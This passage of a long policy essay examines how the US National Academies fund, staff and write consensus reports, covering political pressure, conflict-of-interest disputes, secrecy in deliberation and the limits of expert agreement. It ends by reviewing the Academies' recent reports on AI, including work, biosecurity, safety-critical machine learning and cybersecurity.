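| Public input before writing | A call for literature, which produced pointers to more than 600 papers | None |
| Outside review before release | 15 reviewers | None |

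Most Academies committees hold at least one public meeting to hear evidence, but this one held none because of its deadline. CEI (2025), a free-market think tank, asked how anyone could write a proper study by September and raised the possibility that someone had begun writing before the committee was formally in place. A simpler explanation is that the committee could draw on assessments of most of the evidence that large teams of climate scientists had already published. A committee reviewing AI risk in 41 days would have far less to draw on.

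James Comer, the Republican chair of the House oversight committee, wrote to McNutt in September 2025 that the fast-track study appeared to be "a blatant partisan act to undermine the Trump administration". According to Zhang, Comer also thought the study was inconsistent with the Academies' purpose, and complained about possible bias among members of the study's committee and the use of private donors' funds.

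The charter gives little support to Comer's point about purpose, since the 1863 Act doesn't forbid unrequested reports and the habit of waiting to be asked began with Joseph Henry. Comer had a stronger case for treating the choice of question as political in itself. Anyone who knew the climate literature could have guessed what a competent committee would conclude, and the Academies timed the report to reach the EPA before it decided. McNutt defended the study by saying that federal policy should rest on the best available evidence. That is a good reason to do it, but it also applies to hundreds of questions the Academies have never paid to study.

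The EPA finalised the rescission in February 2026. The Academy had acted quickly, without a government request and with its own money, but its firm conclusion had not stopped the policy. This was a hard case, because the administration had announced its intention before the study began, and an agency can have legal reasons for dropping a rule whatever the science shows. The report may still matter to judges deciding whether the EPA acted reasonably. But if a clear report on a mature science had so little effect on the agency, a body reporting on AI shouldn't expect to have more.

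### The threat to all federal funding

The Academies' opponents soon went from criticising reports to trying to cut off funding. Their main target was a climate science chapter in a manual for judges that the Academies produce with the Federal Judicial Center, the education arm of the federal courts. In January 2026, 27 Republican state attorneys general complained that the chapter was biased. The Center removed the chapter from its online manual, but McNutt refused to take it off the Academies' website.

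In March the attorneys general asked federal agencies to consider debarment, which would exclude the Academies "from all federal contracts and grants across the executive branch", according to the Nebraska Attorney General. Eleven House Republicans made a similar request in May in the Office of Rep. Burlison's *Letter to Secretary Duffy and Director Vought*, which also cites the announcement of the endangerment study. Russ Vought, the White House budget director, said "On it" in a public response.

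Trump joined in on July 19, a few days after the Academies published another climate report, on how much climate change contributes to particular weather disasters. He ordered officials to consider suspending or debarring the Academies, according to *Trump Proposes Defunding National Academies* (Zhang, 2026). "Our Taxpayers should not be funding Climate Fraud," he wrote, as quoted in *Trump threatens National Academies over climate work* (Clark, 2026).

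On August 7 the Academies announced a review of how they had produced the judges' chapter, and said the chapter would not appear on their website in the meantime. They stressed that the review concerned their procedures and "not … the validity of climate science", according to *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process* (Clark, 2026). The Academies' stated principles include a promise never to remove past reports that have passed peer review, though they could argue that a chapter in a manual isn't such a report. They had kept the chapter online for months after the attorneys general complained, and took it down 19 days after the president threatened their funding. It's hard to believe the threat played no part, though the timing doesn't prove that it was the reason.

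The safeguards on individual studies prevent an agency that pays for a study from rewriting the text, but they don't prevent a government that supplies nearly half of an institution's revenue from punishing the institution afterwards for a text the government dislikes, including one that somebody else paid for.

The Academies have since hired a lobbying firm led by Roy Blunt, a former Republican senator. In August, Comer demanded documents that the Academy had withheld, according to *Comer Demands National Academy of Sciences Turn Over Withheld Documents* (2026), a post on Watts Up With That?, a blog critical of mainstream climate science.

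The debarment dispute was still open at the end of September 2026. Callen and Robbins (2026) point out in *In Law360, Trump Debarment Threat Calls for Targeted Defense Plan* that an agency normally starts such a case itself. Robbins, a lawyer, says in Federal News Network's *A dispute involving the National Academies* (2026) that things get complicated "when the president weighs in with an apparent conclusion". Schekman told Zhang that the Academy's leaders had tried to keep a low profile to avoid antagonising the administration, but "sadly, this did nothing to limit the attacks".

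### Questions and money for a machine learning body

A machine learning body that depended on one government would have the same problems and fewer other sources of money. The US government buys AI systems and wants American companies to lead in building them. Its agencies might pay for studies of how to adopt AI but never for studies of whether to restrict it, and no rule about drafts or reviewers would prevent that. If the contracts stopped, a new body couldn't live on its investments or quadruple its dues, so it might well avoid awkward subjects even if no official asked it to.

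Foundations could fund studies of questions that no agency will ask, and donors paid for the Academies' recent paper on AI and cybersecurity. The National Academies' *Donor Impact Report* credits private giving with supporting the organisation's independence and agility. But a foundation also chooses what to fund, and critics will notice which foundation is paying. Republicans on the House Science Committee objected that sponsors of the study of weather disasters, including the Bezos Earth Fund, were "known for their progressive environmental leanings".

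That study also shows how much pressure privately funded work can attract. *Inside the campaign to discredit a key climate science report* (Hiar, Clark and Harvey, 2026) reports that an opposition research firm sent at least nine records requests to public universities where committee members worked, and that two people left the 15-person panel amid the scrutiny. In AI safety, some of the largest donors already believe the risk of catastrophe is serious. A body that took their money and then reported a serious risk would face the same accusation. The Academies' own rule against sponsors who look like advocates might exclude some of these donors.

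AI companies have far more money than most foundations, but they would be paying for a judgement on their own products. The Academies have had trouble with this in medicine, where the watchdog group POGO (2021) complained that they had taken millions of dollars from drug companies and hadn't fully disclosed those ties in a report on alleged overcharging by drug makers. Full disclosure would have given readers a reason to be careful, but it wouldn't have shown whether the money had made any difference, or which other studies of drug prices the Academies might have done without it.

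Losing one sponsor would do less damage to a body that took money from several kinds. But the body wouldn't necessarily have more freedom to choose what it studies. If it copied the Academies' rule that every sponsor must agree to a substantive change, each added sponsor could veto widening a study already under way.

An unrestricted endowment would give the most freedom, and such funding let the NAS act in August 2025. A $50 million endowment that paid out 4 percent a year, the rate the Academy has used, would provide $2 million a year for questions that nobody else wants to fund. But someone would have to donate the $50 million, and many of the people who care enough about AI to do so either made their money from it or have strong views about its dangers.

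## How a study committee reaches one agreed text

A consensus report requires ten or twenty experts to sign the same text, whoever pays for the study. Most committees end up unanimous, according to a 2005 booklet for new members in EPA's *NRC Report Development Procedures*. The evidence may have convinced every member, or the wording may be loose enough that nobody minds signing it. A legislator who reads only the report can't easily tell which happened.

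### Choosing the members

To find members for the imagined Commerce Department study of AI safety tests, the Academies' staff ask academy members, earlier volunteers, professional societies and other experts for names. The department can suggest people but can't choose them. The staff's list goes through several levels of approval, and the president of the NAS, who also chairs the National Research Council, makes the provisional appointments.

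The staff look for a balance of views as well as the right expertise. They expect members to have opinions, and if a committee looks lopsided they usually add people. *Conflicts of interest among committee members in the National Academies' genetically engineered crop study* (Krimsky and Schwab, 2017) quotes the Academies' account of one such case. After public comments and two resignations, the Academies added a member with experience in molecular biology and two with expertise in sociology to a committee on genetically engineered crops. That brought the committee to 20 members, which is large for the Academies.

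The Academies post each provisional roster online and take public comments on it for 20 days, according to the National Academies' *Provide Comments on a Project*. The appointments become final only after the members discuss one another's views and financial ties in a closed session at the first meeting.

Few of these people need to belong to an academy. The National Academies publish the number of their volunteers but not the share who are elected members. The 2005 booklets list academy membership only as one thing that staff consider. At least four members of the crops committee, including its chair, Fred Gould, belonged to the NAS, or about a fifth of the committee. Other committees may be quite different, so this isn't an estimate of the average.

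Exclusive membership has a more certain influence at two other points. Academy members elect the NAS president, who appoints the committees. They also make up the entire Report Review Committee, which oversees the outside review of every report. The National Academies list 16 people on that committee, including one computer scientist, Fred Schneider of Cornell. The Commerce Department's committee could consist entirely of machine learning researchers who belong to no academy, but its draft would still have to pass a review that academy members oversee.

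### The lawsuit and the law

Several of these steps are legal requirements, and Congress wrote them after three animal welfare groups sued to get into a committee's meetings.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires federal advisory committees to announce their meetings, open them to the public, keep minutes and let people inspect their documents. It covers any committee that an agency has "established or utilized". Just before the House voted on the bill, the chairman of the committee that developed it told a colleague that the bill would not apply to the NAS, and the Academies worked on that assumption for 25 years.

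In the early 1990s, an Academy committee of 16 began revising a guide to the care of laboratory animals. Institutions funded by the National Institutes of Health had to follow the guide. The committee held public forums but deliberated in private, and three groups sued for access to its deliberations and records. A district court ruled against them in 1994.

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reversed that ruling in January 1997. Judge Laurence Silberman's opinion in *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. Shalala* relies mostly on an earlier case about the American Bar Association, which had been advising the Justice Department on judicial nominees. In that case, the Supreme Court held in 1989 that the Act didn't cover the bar association's committee, and it gave NAS committees as the "paradigmatic example" of what "utilized" did cover.

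The Academy replied that this was a passing remark in a case that didn't involve it, and that no agency controlled the animal care committee. Silberman accepted both points but still ruled against the Academy. The Supreme Court had focused on who created and funded an organisation and whether it existed to advise the government. Congress had created the Academy to answer the government's requests, and the government paid for that work.

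The Academy had warned that open meetings would make members less candid. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the Academy also argued that the Act would make it less independent, because the Act requires government officials to help oversee advisory committees. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. In December 1997 Congress settled the matter by amending the Act. U.S. Congress' *P.L. 92–463* (1972) now excludes any committee that the NAS creates from its definition of an advisory committee. In exchange, the Academy got its own set of rules, called Section 15.

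Section 15 works by restricting agencies. Under the U.S. Code's *Requirements relating to National Academy of Sciences*, an agency may not use advice from an Academy committee that worked under an agreement with an agency if any agency managed or controlled the committee. The Academy also has to:

- publish the names and short biographies of the people it means to appoint, and let the public comment;
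- make its "best efforts" to keep out anyone with a relevant conflict of interest, unless the conflict is unavoidable and the Academy discloses it promptly;
- make its best efforts to see that the committee is "fairly balanced as determined by the Academy";
- open the meetings at which the committee gathers evidence from outsiders, and release what outsiders submit in writing;
- publish a brief summary of each closed meeting;
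- publish the final report and, afterwards, the names of the main outside reviewers.

The Academy decides what counts as balanced and which conflicts are unavoidable, so an outsider who disagrees has little recourse. The rules also apply only when a committee works under an agreement with an agency, so the 2025 study of greenhouse gases, which the NAS paid for itself, seems to fall outside them. Evidence sessions must be open, but Section 15 doesn't require a committee to hold any.

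The Academy can close an evidence session to protect information that agencies may withhold under the Freedom of Information Act, such as classified material and trade secrets. That exception would matter a lot in the Commerce Department's study. If an AI company showed the committee test results for an unreleased model, the committee could probably see them in private. The committee would know more, but readers of its report couldn't check that evidence.

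Some people who served on committees thought the 1997 law went too far. Frederick Anderson, a lawyer with 30 years' experience of Academy panels, argued in *Improving Scientific Advice to Government* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2003) that panels were coming to resemble "public hearings before neutral science judges". He thought that the paperwork and public attention put off the best scientists, and that the search for neutral members left panels with less expertise. He acknowledged that his evidence was impressionistic, but he had noticed a real difficulty, which is that people who know more about a subject are more likely to have money or a reputation at stake in it.

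### Ties to industry

The rules on conflicts of interest have grown stricter over time. Under the National Academies' *Confidential Conflict of Interest and Disclosure Form*, last revised in January 2025, a person has a financial conflict if they have a current financial interest that the committee's work could affect "directly and predictably". Shares and patents count if they are worth at least $15,000. A current job, paid consulting role or board seat also counts if the work could affect the organisation's finances. Research money from such an organisation counts too, unless it was awarded on merit and without restrictions on the research or its publication. Anyone with a financial conflict can serve only in rare cases.

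Members must also list relevant ties from the past five years and any public statements taking a position on the committee's central issues. The Academies publish these disclosures when they announce the committee and again in its report. So a researcher who had called for a halt to training larger AI models could serve on the Commerce Department's committee if she disclosed that, but an employee of a company whose tests were under study normally couldn't.

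Twenty years ago the Academies asked committee members for less information about conflicts of interest than they do now, and published much less of it. In *Ensuring Independence and Objectivity at The National Academies*, Goozner and Maudlin (2006) reviewed 21 committees with 320 members for the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a health advocacy group. They counted a direct conflict wherever a member had a financial tie, within the past five years, to a company or industry with a stake in the committee's subject. At least 56 members, or 18 percent, had such a conflict. The Academies had disclosed fewer than half of these ties on their website. The reviewers judged that 66 members leaned towards industry, while only 9 worked for or were close to environmental, health or public interest groups.

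The 18 percent doesn't apply to Academies committees in general. Goozner and Maudlin didn't choose the 21 committees at random, and most dealt with health or environmental regulation, where industry has the most at stake. They also defined conflicts of interest more broadly than the Academies, which at the time counted only current interests. But they had only public records and may have missed some ties. They noted that they hadn't judged the quality of any report.

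Two of their cases show the difference the definitions made. The Academies put David Bellinger of Harvard on a committee about the risks and benefits of eating seafood, although he had just finished an industry-funded study of the same question. The Academies said he had no conflict because he had completed the work before the committee began. Richard Bull, a member of a panel on perchlorate, a chemical in rocket fuel, was also supposed to have finished his industry work. Then a group representing perchlorate users publicised a new report, commissioned by defence contractors, that found traces of the chemical harmless. Bull had co-written the report, and the Academies made him resign. The staff had relied on members' disclosures without checking them independently.

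Krimsky and Schwab looked at one committee much more closely. Its May 2016 report on genetically engineered crops stated that the committee had found no conflicts of interest among its 20 members. Using journal articles, CVs and patent records from 2012 to 2016, Krimsky and Schwab found that six of them had financial conflicts. Five had research funding from companies, five had patents or patent applications, and four had both. All ten interests favoured genetic engineering. Five of the six members had at least one interest that seemed to meet the Academies' definition of a conflict.

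The Academies had also taken up to $5 million each from Monsanto, DuPont and Dow. The report named the foundations and the government department that paid for the study, but did not mention these companies' gifts to the Academies.

The National Academies (2017) replied the next day that every member had complied with a "stringent, well-defined, and transparent" policy, and that it was "unfair and disingenuous" of the critics to apply their own idea of a conflict. They pointed out that the committee had reviewed about 1,000 publications, held three public meetings and 15 webinars, and posted the funding sources of hundreds of the studies it cited. That is all relevant to the report's quality, but the Academies didn't dispute any of the ten ties or explain why the five members' patents and grants fell outside their own definition of a conflict.

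Krimsky and Schwab's paper has limits too. Schwab worked for Food & Water Watch, an advocacy group critical of these crops. A patent that belongs to a university may earn its inventor nothing. The paper doesn't show that any conclusion in the report was wrong or would have been different with other authors. Its most troubling finding is that the six members with ties supplied all of the committee's expertise in plant biotechnology, molecular biology, plant breeding, weed science and food science. If the Academies had removed them, someone from outside those fields might have had to write the chapter on how the crops work.

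Two months later the Academies began tightening the policy. Taylor, in *National Academies Revise Conflict of Interest Policy*, reports that Marcia McNutt announced the revision at the NAS annual meeting in May 2017. Reports would now name members whose conflicts the Academies had judged unavoidable, who had previously been named only on the website. According to an article on GMWatch, a site opposed to genetically modified crops, an official said the Academies had found a relevant conflict for 14 of the roughly 5,500 experts who served on panels the year before. That is about a quarter of one percent, while Goozner and Maudlin found 18 percent, and Krimsky and Schwab found 30 percent on one committee. The choice of committees explains part of the gap. The rest probably comes from differences in how conflicts were defined and who looked for them.

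The current form meets some of the critics' demands. Krimsky and Schwab wanted members to disclose three years of ties, and the Academies now ask for five. POGO had also pressed for wider disclosure in 2021. But Krimsky and Schwab wanted the Academies to drop the $10,000 threshold for investments, and the Academies instead raised it to $15,000.

### Behind closed doors

After hearing the evidence, a committee meets in private. A brief public summary of each closed meeting lists the attendees and the topics discussed, but not what anyone argued or concluded. Members usually draft separate chapters, staff help combine them, and the whole committee takes responsibility for the result. Readers normally can't find out who wrote each part.

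Anderson defended this privacy. He argued that away from interest groups, scientists can drop positions they have taken in public, and that closed sessions "give peer pressure more leeway to function effectively". By peer pressure he meant the pressure to defend a claim in front of people who know the subject. But a member can also give way because she is tired, outnumbered or junior to the chair, and readers can't tell from the finished text why she did.

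Outside reviewers then read the draft. The committee has to answer their comments but needn't accept them, and one or two independent arbiters judge whether the answers are good enough. Under National Academies guidelines, reviewers judge whether the evidence and arguments are sound, not whether they agree with the findings. They also check that the committee admits where the evidence is incomplete and where a conclusion depends mainly on value judgements. Anderson said that review had led committees to rewrite reports and change major conclusions. A favourable review therefore means that several more experts found the argument sound, though they may not share the conclusion.

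A member who still disagrees can dissent. Under the older guidelines that the EPA reprinted, she could write a dissent of up to 5,000 words, which the committee had to include as an appendix and mention in the introduction. The dissent couldn't go beyond the committee's task or misrepresent the majority, and the chair of the Report Review Committee settled any doubts about what it could include. The current review guidelines require every author to approve the final text and don't mention dissents, though other rules may still provide for them.

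Dissents are rare. The booklet for new members urged them to seek consensus, but "not at the cost of substantially weakening their analyses and conclusions", and advised that explaining a disagreement could be more useful than a unanimous text with little in it. For studies of risk, it told committees to separate conclusions based on evidence from those based on informed judgement. Anderson was less keen on dissents and thought they gave interest groups a last chance to grandstand. A member considering a dissent also has to consider that it may reduce the report's influence, including on all the points where she agrees with it.

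### The geneticists' numbers

*Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006), by the philosopher and historian John Beatty, describes a committee that faced this choice. In 1955, while the United States was testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, the NAS set up a panel to assess the genetic effects of radiation. Warren Weaver, a mathematician at the Rockefeller Foundation, chaired it, and most of its members were leading geneticists.

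They agreed that radiation causes mutations in reproductive cells, that most mutations with a noticeable effect are harmful, and that even a small dose causes some mutations. They disagreed about the size of the harm. Weaver asked the geneticists to estimate separately how much damage a given dose to the whole US population would do to later generations. Some declined because they doubted that anybody knew enough to say, and the others gave estimates that differed widely.

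The panel then had to decide how much of this to tell the public. Members worried that readers who saw such a wide spread would lose confidence in the panel's advice. The 1956 public report left out how far the estimates differed. It recommended that the average person receive no more than 10 roentgens of radiation to the reproductive cells, above the natural background, by age 30.

The panel had some good reasons for this. Its members agreed that extra radiation does genetic harm, and their disagreement about how much could easily have obscured that agreement. Someone who wanted to continue testing could have quoted the lowest estimate and ignored the rest. If even the lowest estimate had justified a limit of 10 roentgens, the spread wouldn't have affected the recommendation.

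But other decisions besides the limit also depended on the size of the harm. The public also got radiation from medical X-rays, and the country was about to build nuclear power stations. Anyone weighing those benefits against damage to later generations needed to know roughly how much damage to expect, and the experts couldn't say. The panel agreed on a recommendation and on part of an assessment of the evidence. By leaving out the spread, it let readers think that its members agreed on the rest of the assessment too.

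### When agreement is evidence

A reader learns very little from a committee's unanimity if most committees end up unanimous. Suppose that 98 percent of committees reach unanimity when the evidence for their main conclusion is strong, and 90 percent do when it is weak. Unanimity then multiplies the odds that the evidence is strong by 98/90, or about 1.09, which would move a reader who started at 50 percent to 52 percent. These figures are invented, but the result will be similar whenever both rates are high. A reader learns much more from what the members were willing to sign. The 2025 committee described the evidence that greenhouse gases harm human health as "beyond scientific dispute". That wording is hard to get past sixteen experts and their reviewers unless it is true, while "more research is needed" is easy to get past them.

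The philosopher Boaz Miller argues in *When Is Consensus Knowledge Based?* (2013) that an agreement deserves trust when shared knowledge is the best explanation for it, and he gives three conditions for that. People can also agree because they share an interest or happen to have made the same mistake.

To agree on one text, the experts need to share standards of evidence and mean the same things by their terms. Academies committees can't take this for granted, because they deliberately mix disciplines, but they have six months to two years to discover, for example, that a biologist and an economist use "risk" differently. A committee on AI would need that time, because some researchers would accept a laboratory demonstration that a model deceives its overseers as evidence about models in use, while others would want to see it happen outside the laboratory.

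Miller also requires that different kinds of evidence appear to point the same way. No procedure can supply this if the field doesn't have it. The greenhouse gas committee had evidence from thermometers, satellites, ice cores and basic physics. In 1956 the geneticists had experiments on flies and mice, which both showed that radiation causes mutations, but they had very little evidence of how many harmful mutations a given dose would cause in people. So their agreement meets Miller's requirement on whether radiation causes harm, but not on how much.

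The remaining condition is social diversity. If people with different backgrounds and interests reach the same conclusion, a shared bias is a less likely explanation, so it matters who sits on a committee even if every member is honest. The crops committee had sociologists, a lawyer and an ecologist as well as plant scientists, which helps. But all the financial interests that Krimsky and Schwab found were on one side, and the people who had them knew the most about the technology. When the report drew on their expertise, the other members may have agreed mostly because they trusted their colleagues.

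In *Three Criteria for Consensus Conferences* (2016), Jacob Stegenga, another philosopher, proposes criteria for a narrower case, meetings at which experts combine a mass of conflicting evidence, as medical panels often do. The experts should consider all the available evidence and judge it by several relevant standards, such as the quality of a study and how well it applies to the question. The meeting should also bring their assessments closer together, which Stegenga calls *constraint*. He thinks these conferences can easily meet the first two criteria but often have difficulty achieving constraint.

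Academies committees look much the same. The crops committee made a serious attempt to consider all the evidence, drawing on 1,000 publications and 15 webinars. A committee on AI would find this harder, because companies hold a lot of the relevant evidence and don't have to share it. A mixed committee with a year to talk should be good at judging evidence by several standards.

Constraint is more difficult because committees have to produce an agreed text, and members can agree on wording without changing their assessments. In 1956, the geneticists agreed on 10 roentgens without agreeing on how much harm that much radiation would do. The Academies' review procedure would not reliably catch this today, since the reviewers see only the draft. They can ask whether the evidence supports a sentence, but they can't see that one author takes it to mean a small risk and another a large one.

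### Twelve experts and one sentence

Suppose the members of two committees of twelve experts estimate how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe in the next 20 years. In both committees, the estimates range from 1 to 40 percent.

| | Committee A | Committee B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimates (percent) | 1, 8, 8, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 12, 12, 15, 40 | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 17, 25, 30, 35, 40, 40 |
| Median | 10 | 10 |
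| Range | 1 to 40 | 1 to 40 |
| Members above 5 percent | 11 | 6 |
| Agreed sentence | "The risk is serious and deserves urgent attention." | "The risk is serious and deserves urgent attention." |

A legislator who hears only the median will think that the typical expert puts the risk at about 10 percent. That is true of Committee A, but nobody on Committee B gave a figure between 3 and 17 percent. She can see from the range that the experts disagree, but Committee A will look badly divided even though ten of its twelve members gave figures between 8 and 15 percent. Even with both the median and the range, she can't tell the two committees apart.

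A legislator can't tell from the agreed sentence how likely the members think a catastrophe is, because members with very different estimates can sign it. Someone who puts the chance at 1 percent can sign because they think that is high enough to justify a warning, and someone who puts it at 40 percent can sign because a weak warning is better than none. Suppose the legislator is considering a costly safety law that she thinks is worthwhile only if the risk is above 5 percent. In Committee A, 11 members put the risk above 5 percent and one does not, while Committee B is evenly split, but she reads the same sentence from both.

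A committee can make its words more exact, as the UN's climate panel does by tying terms such as "likely" to ranges of probability. But this helps only if the members agree on a range. Committee B could honestly agree only on a range wide enough to include nearly all of its members' estimates, so it might as well print the individual estimates.

But discussion can fix some problems with the numbers. Perhaps the six members of Committee B who gave lower estimates took "catastrophe" to mean human extinction, while the other six included any accident that kills a million people. Twelve separate forms wouldn't reveal this, but discussion probably would. The committee could then split the question in two and might find that it nearly agrees on both parts. In other cases, a member may change her estimate because a colleague points out a study she had missed or an error in one she had relied on.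 The agreed text then reflects what members learned from each other, which a tally of their initial estimates could not.

An agreed text is also much easier to use. An agency can cite it when it writes a rule, and a judge can quote it. Legislators are badly placed to judge which of twelve experts to believe, and with an agreed text they don't have to. A text that has been through a year of argument and a hostile review is likely to contain fewer mistakes than any one member's first draft. Because all the members sign it, an opponent can't dismiss it as the work of the committee's two or three best-known alarmists.

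The committee could keep most of these advantages and also publish its members' anonymous estimates from before and after the discussion. Readers could then see whether the discussion had brought the estimates closer together or only produced a sentence that every member could accept. Some people would quote whichever number suited them, as the geneticists feared in 1956. But under the geneticists' solution, the public could not learn from the report that the experts who had agreed on 10 roentgens disagreed widely about what such a dose would do.

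## What the National Academies have said about AI

Between November 2024 and June 2026, the National Academies published three consensus studies and one shorter paper on the effects and dangers of AI. Their findings are mostly careful and useful. But none of the four discusses the possibility that people could lose control of advanced AI, which was among the main things that alarmed Congress in September 2026.

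The consensus studies are the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025), *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), on biological threats, and *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), on machines such as cars and surgical robots that can injure people when they fail. The shorter paper is Bliss, England and Vigna's *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026).

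| Subject | Who asked | Who paid | Authors (academy members) | Request to release | Recommendations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work | Congress | National Science Foundation | 10 (4) | January 2021 to November 2024, nearly 47 months | No |
| Life sciences | President Biden | Defense Department and NAS | 12 (1) | October 2023 to March 2025, 16 months | Yes |
| Safety-critical machines | No government body named | Open Philanthropy | 10 (2) | At least 15 months, to October 2025 | No |
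| Cybersecurity | No government body named | A family's legacy fund | 3 (1) | Start date unclear, to June 2026 | No |

The four rosters list 35 authors in total. Eight belonged to one of the three academies, but only one, the labour economist Lawrence Katz, belonged to the NAS itself, so the NAS's long sequence of ballots had almost no direct effect on who wrote these documents. Three of the 35 worked for Microsoft and none for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, though Jack Clark of Anthropic was one of the nine outside reviewers of the study of AI and work.

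### Who set the questions

Congress asked for the study of AI and work in a defence law that took effect on January 1, 2021 (U.S. Code, *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative*, 2024). According to *CIV*, a forum summary, the law required the National Science Foundation to commission a study of AI's impact on American workers and to send Congress findings and recommendations within two years. The National Academies' statement of task for the committee covers the same subject but ends, "It will not provide recommendations." If the summary is right, the resulting review of the evidence came nearly two years late and without the recommendations Congress had requested.

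President Biden requested the life sciences study in his October 2023 executive order on AI, which also set the 10^26 reporting threshold. He asked how AI could increase the risk of biological attacks or accidents, whether government biological data could add to that risk if developers trained models on it, and how AI could help with defence. He also asked for recommendations, according to the National Academies' project page, and the committee made several.

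Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded a lot of research on catastrophic risk from AI, paid for the study of safety-critical machines. The Academies' rule against sponsors who look like advocates did not exclude the foundation. The study covered fairly traditional engineering questions, such as how to test a system that contains a machine learning model and what to do when nobody can explain the model's output. The National Academies ruled out recommendations in this study as well.

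Committees that are supposed to assess evidence without making recommendations still give some advice, but they seem less likely to say who should act on it. The safety-critical committee, for example, found that "new standards, regulations, and testing methods are needed" without saying who should carry this out. The life sciences committee could make recommendations, and it was more specific. It told the Defense Department and the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, to set up a particular kind of monitoring, so a reader can check later whether they did.

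### What the committees found

The committee on AI and work was the most cautious of the three. It compared AI to steam and electricity, which eventually changed most of the economy, and urged policymakers to prepare for a wide range of outcomes. The summary in the National Academies' report includes estimates that AI could raise American economic growth from about 1.4 percent a year to 3 percent, with strong caveats about their uncertainty. The committee also considered a future in which AI outperforms people at nearly everything and human labour loses much of its value, but thought this unlikely in the near term. Its most practical conclusion was that the country needs to track AI's progress and its effects on workers in close to real time. Blatt (2024) put this conclusion first in *U.S. Should Build Capacity to Rapidly Detect and Respond to AI Developments*.

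Another of its eleven findings is that large further advances are highly likely but experts "do not agree on the exact details and timing". This is partly a report of opinion, but it is too vague for a legislator to tell whether the experts differ by two years or fifty, or how many are at each end of that range.

The life sciences committee gave sharper answers. It examined three ways in which someone might misuse AI tools for biology, and the National Academies' summary of its report rates each:

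- Existing tools could already design toxins, but an attack with one would probably do only local harm.
- Tools could predict a few features related to how dangerous a pathogen is, but lacked the data to do this well.
- No available tool could design a new virus from scratch, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train one to do so.

An attacker with a good design would still have to make it in a laboratory, and AI did not necessarily make that easier. The committee knew these judgements might not last, so it recommended an "if-then" strategy, in which the government watches for the data that a dangerous capability would require. For example, if someone assembles a large dataset linking viral sequences to how diseases spread, officials should start checking for models that can predict transmissibility. This strategy is useful because officials can keep applying it after the committee's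 description of current tools is out of date.

The National Academies' study of safety-critical machines starts from the gap between the accuracy of machine learning and the accuracy that safety requires. Its summary gives the accuracy of the best image-recognition system on a standard test as 97 percent, or 3 errors in every 100 pictures, while a common requirement for safety-critical systems is an error rate of one in a billion. The first error rate is 30 million times the second, though the comparison is loose because mislabelling a picture isn't the same as crashing a car. The committee concluded that better machine learning alone can't close such a gap. Engineers have to build systems that stay safe when the model is wrong, for instance by adding radar to a car's cameras or by having the model flag inputs for which its predictions are uncertain.

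The committee's main finding was that machine learning researchers and safety engineers have different methods and standards and hardly talk to each other. Although its members included several machine learning researchers and employees of Microsoft and IBM, the committee wrote bluntly in the first chapter of the National Academies' report that machine learning researchers "appear ready to enter safety-critical domains without carefully examining all the risks".

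### Keeping up with the models

When Congress asked for the study of AI and work, the leading language model open to outside developers was OpenAI's GPT-3. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, the month the committee held its only in-person meeting. By the time the report appeared in November 2024, OpenAI had released o1-preview, a model that works through a problem at length before answering.

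The delay was embarrassing but probably improved the report. If the committee had met the two-year deadline, it would have reported about a month after ChatGPT came out, with no time to study how people used it, and the report would have been obsolete almost at once.

GPT-4 was also the leading model when Biden ordered the life sciences study. When the study came out on March 14, 2025, the newest models included GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These chatbots matter less to this study because the committee concentrated on specialised biological tools. Donald Trump had revoked Biden's executive order in January, so the request for the study no longer stood when the committee answered it. In June, the administration renamed the AI Safety Institute and changed its mission.

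The finding about viruses also became dated quickly. In September 2025, only six months after the report, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute, a biology research centre, reported that AI models had designed complete genomes for working viruses. These viruses infect only bacteria, and the team started from a well-known natural one, so the result doesn't flatly contradict the committee. One of the researchers, Brian Hie, had written the committee's background paper on AI models.

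The safety-critical committee stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024. Its report came out the following October, after OpenAI had released GPT-5 and Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4.5. The delay hardly affected its conclusions. A new model that halved the error rate on pictures would only narrow the gap from 30 million times to 15 million, and nobody expects a model release to fix the lack of communication between the two professions.

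So a lag of a year or more most undermines claims about what AI can't yet do. Unfortunately, legislators often care most about those claims, because they affect how long a legislator can wait before acting.

Some of the lag comes from contracts and approvals. The study of greenhouse gases, which needed no outside sponsor, took 41 days. In the study of AI and work, the committee's in-person meeting came 26 months after the law, though some of its nine online meetings may have come earlier. But the report took another 20 months after the in-person meeting. Even if the money had been ready on the first day, a report at that pace would have missed several generations of models.

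### The faster format

The Academies have a quicker product, the *rapid expert consultation*, in which a few specialists write about a narrow topic. Three people wrote the one on cybersecurity: Nadya Bliss of Arizona State University; Paul England, a former Microsoft engineer and member of the engineering academy; and Giovanni Vigna of the University of California, Santa Barbara. The Philip and Sima Needleman Family Legacy Fund paid for it through an Academies programme for urgent questions. The statement of task cites only "growing interest" in the subject, so there is no request date from which to measure how long the paper took. The three discussed their work at the spring 2026 meeting of the Academies' Forum on Cyber Resilience, and the paper came out on June 24.

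Its main conclusion is that AI will probably favour attackers in the near term. An attacker can automate most of the work of finding and exploiting a flaw, while a defender still has to coordinate repairs across many teams without breaking anything. In the longer term, defenders could gain the advantage because they can see their own systems and could have AI search them continuously for flaws. It also warns that there is no widely accepted way to measure how good AI systems are at hacking.

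Five outside experts reviewed the draft. The National Academies did not ask them to endorse its conclusions or show them the final version. The same is true for reviewers of consensus studies. But a consensus study "represents the position of the National Academies" on its statement of task, according to the standard notice in each one, and the committee and the institution share responsibility for it. The cybersecurity paper is the responsibility of its three authors alone.

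The paper is therefore a consensus of three people. They are well qualified, and their analysis is worth taking seriously, but the paper can't show what the Academies think, let alone what most experts on AI or computer security think. Even the reviewers may disagree with parts of it.

The press release, Galvin's *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), attributes the message that cybersecurity "must rise" across society to a publication "from the National Academies" without explaining that the views are the authors' own, so readers could easily miss this. In the statement of task, the National Academies barred "formal findings, conclusions, recommendations, or policy advice", but also asked the authors what steps governments and companies might take.

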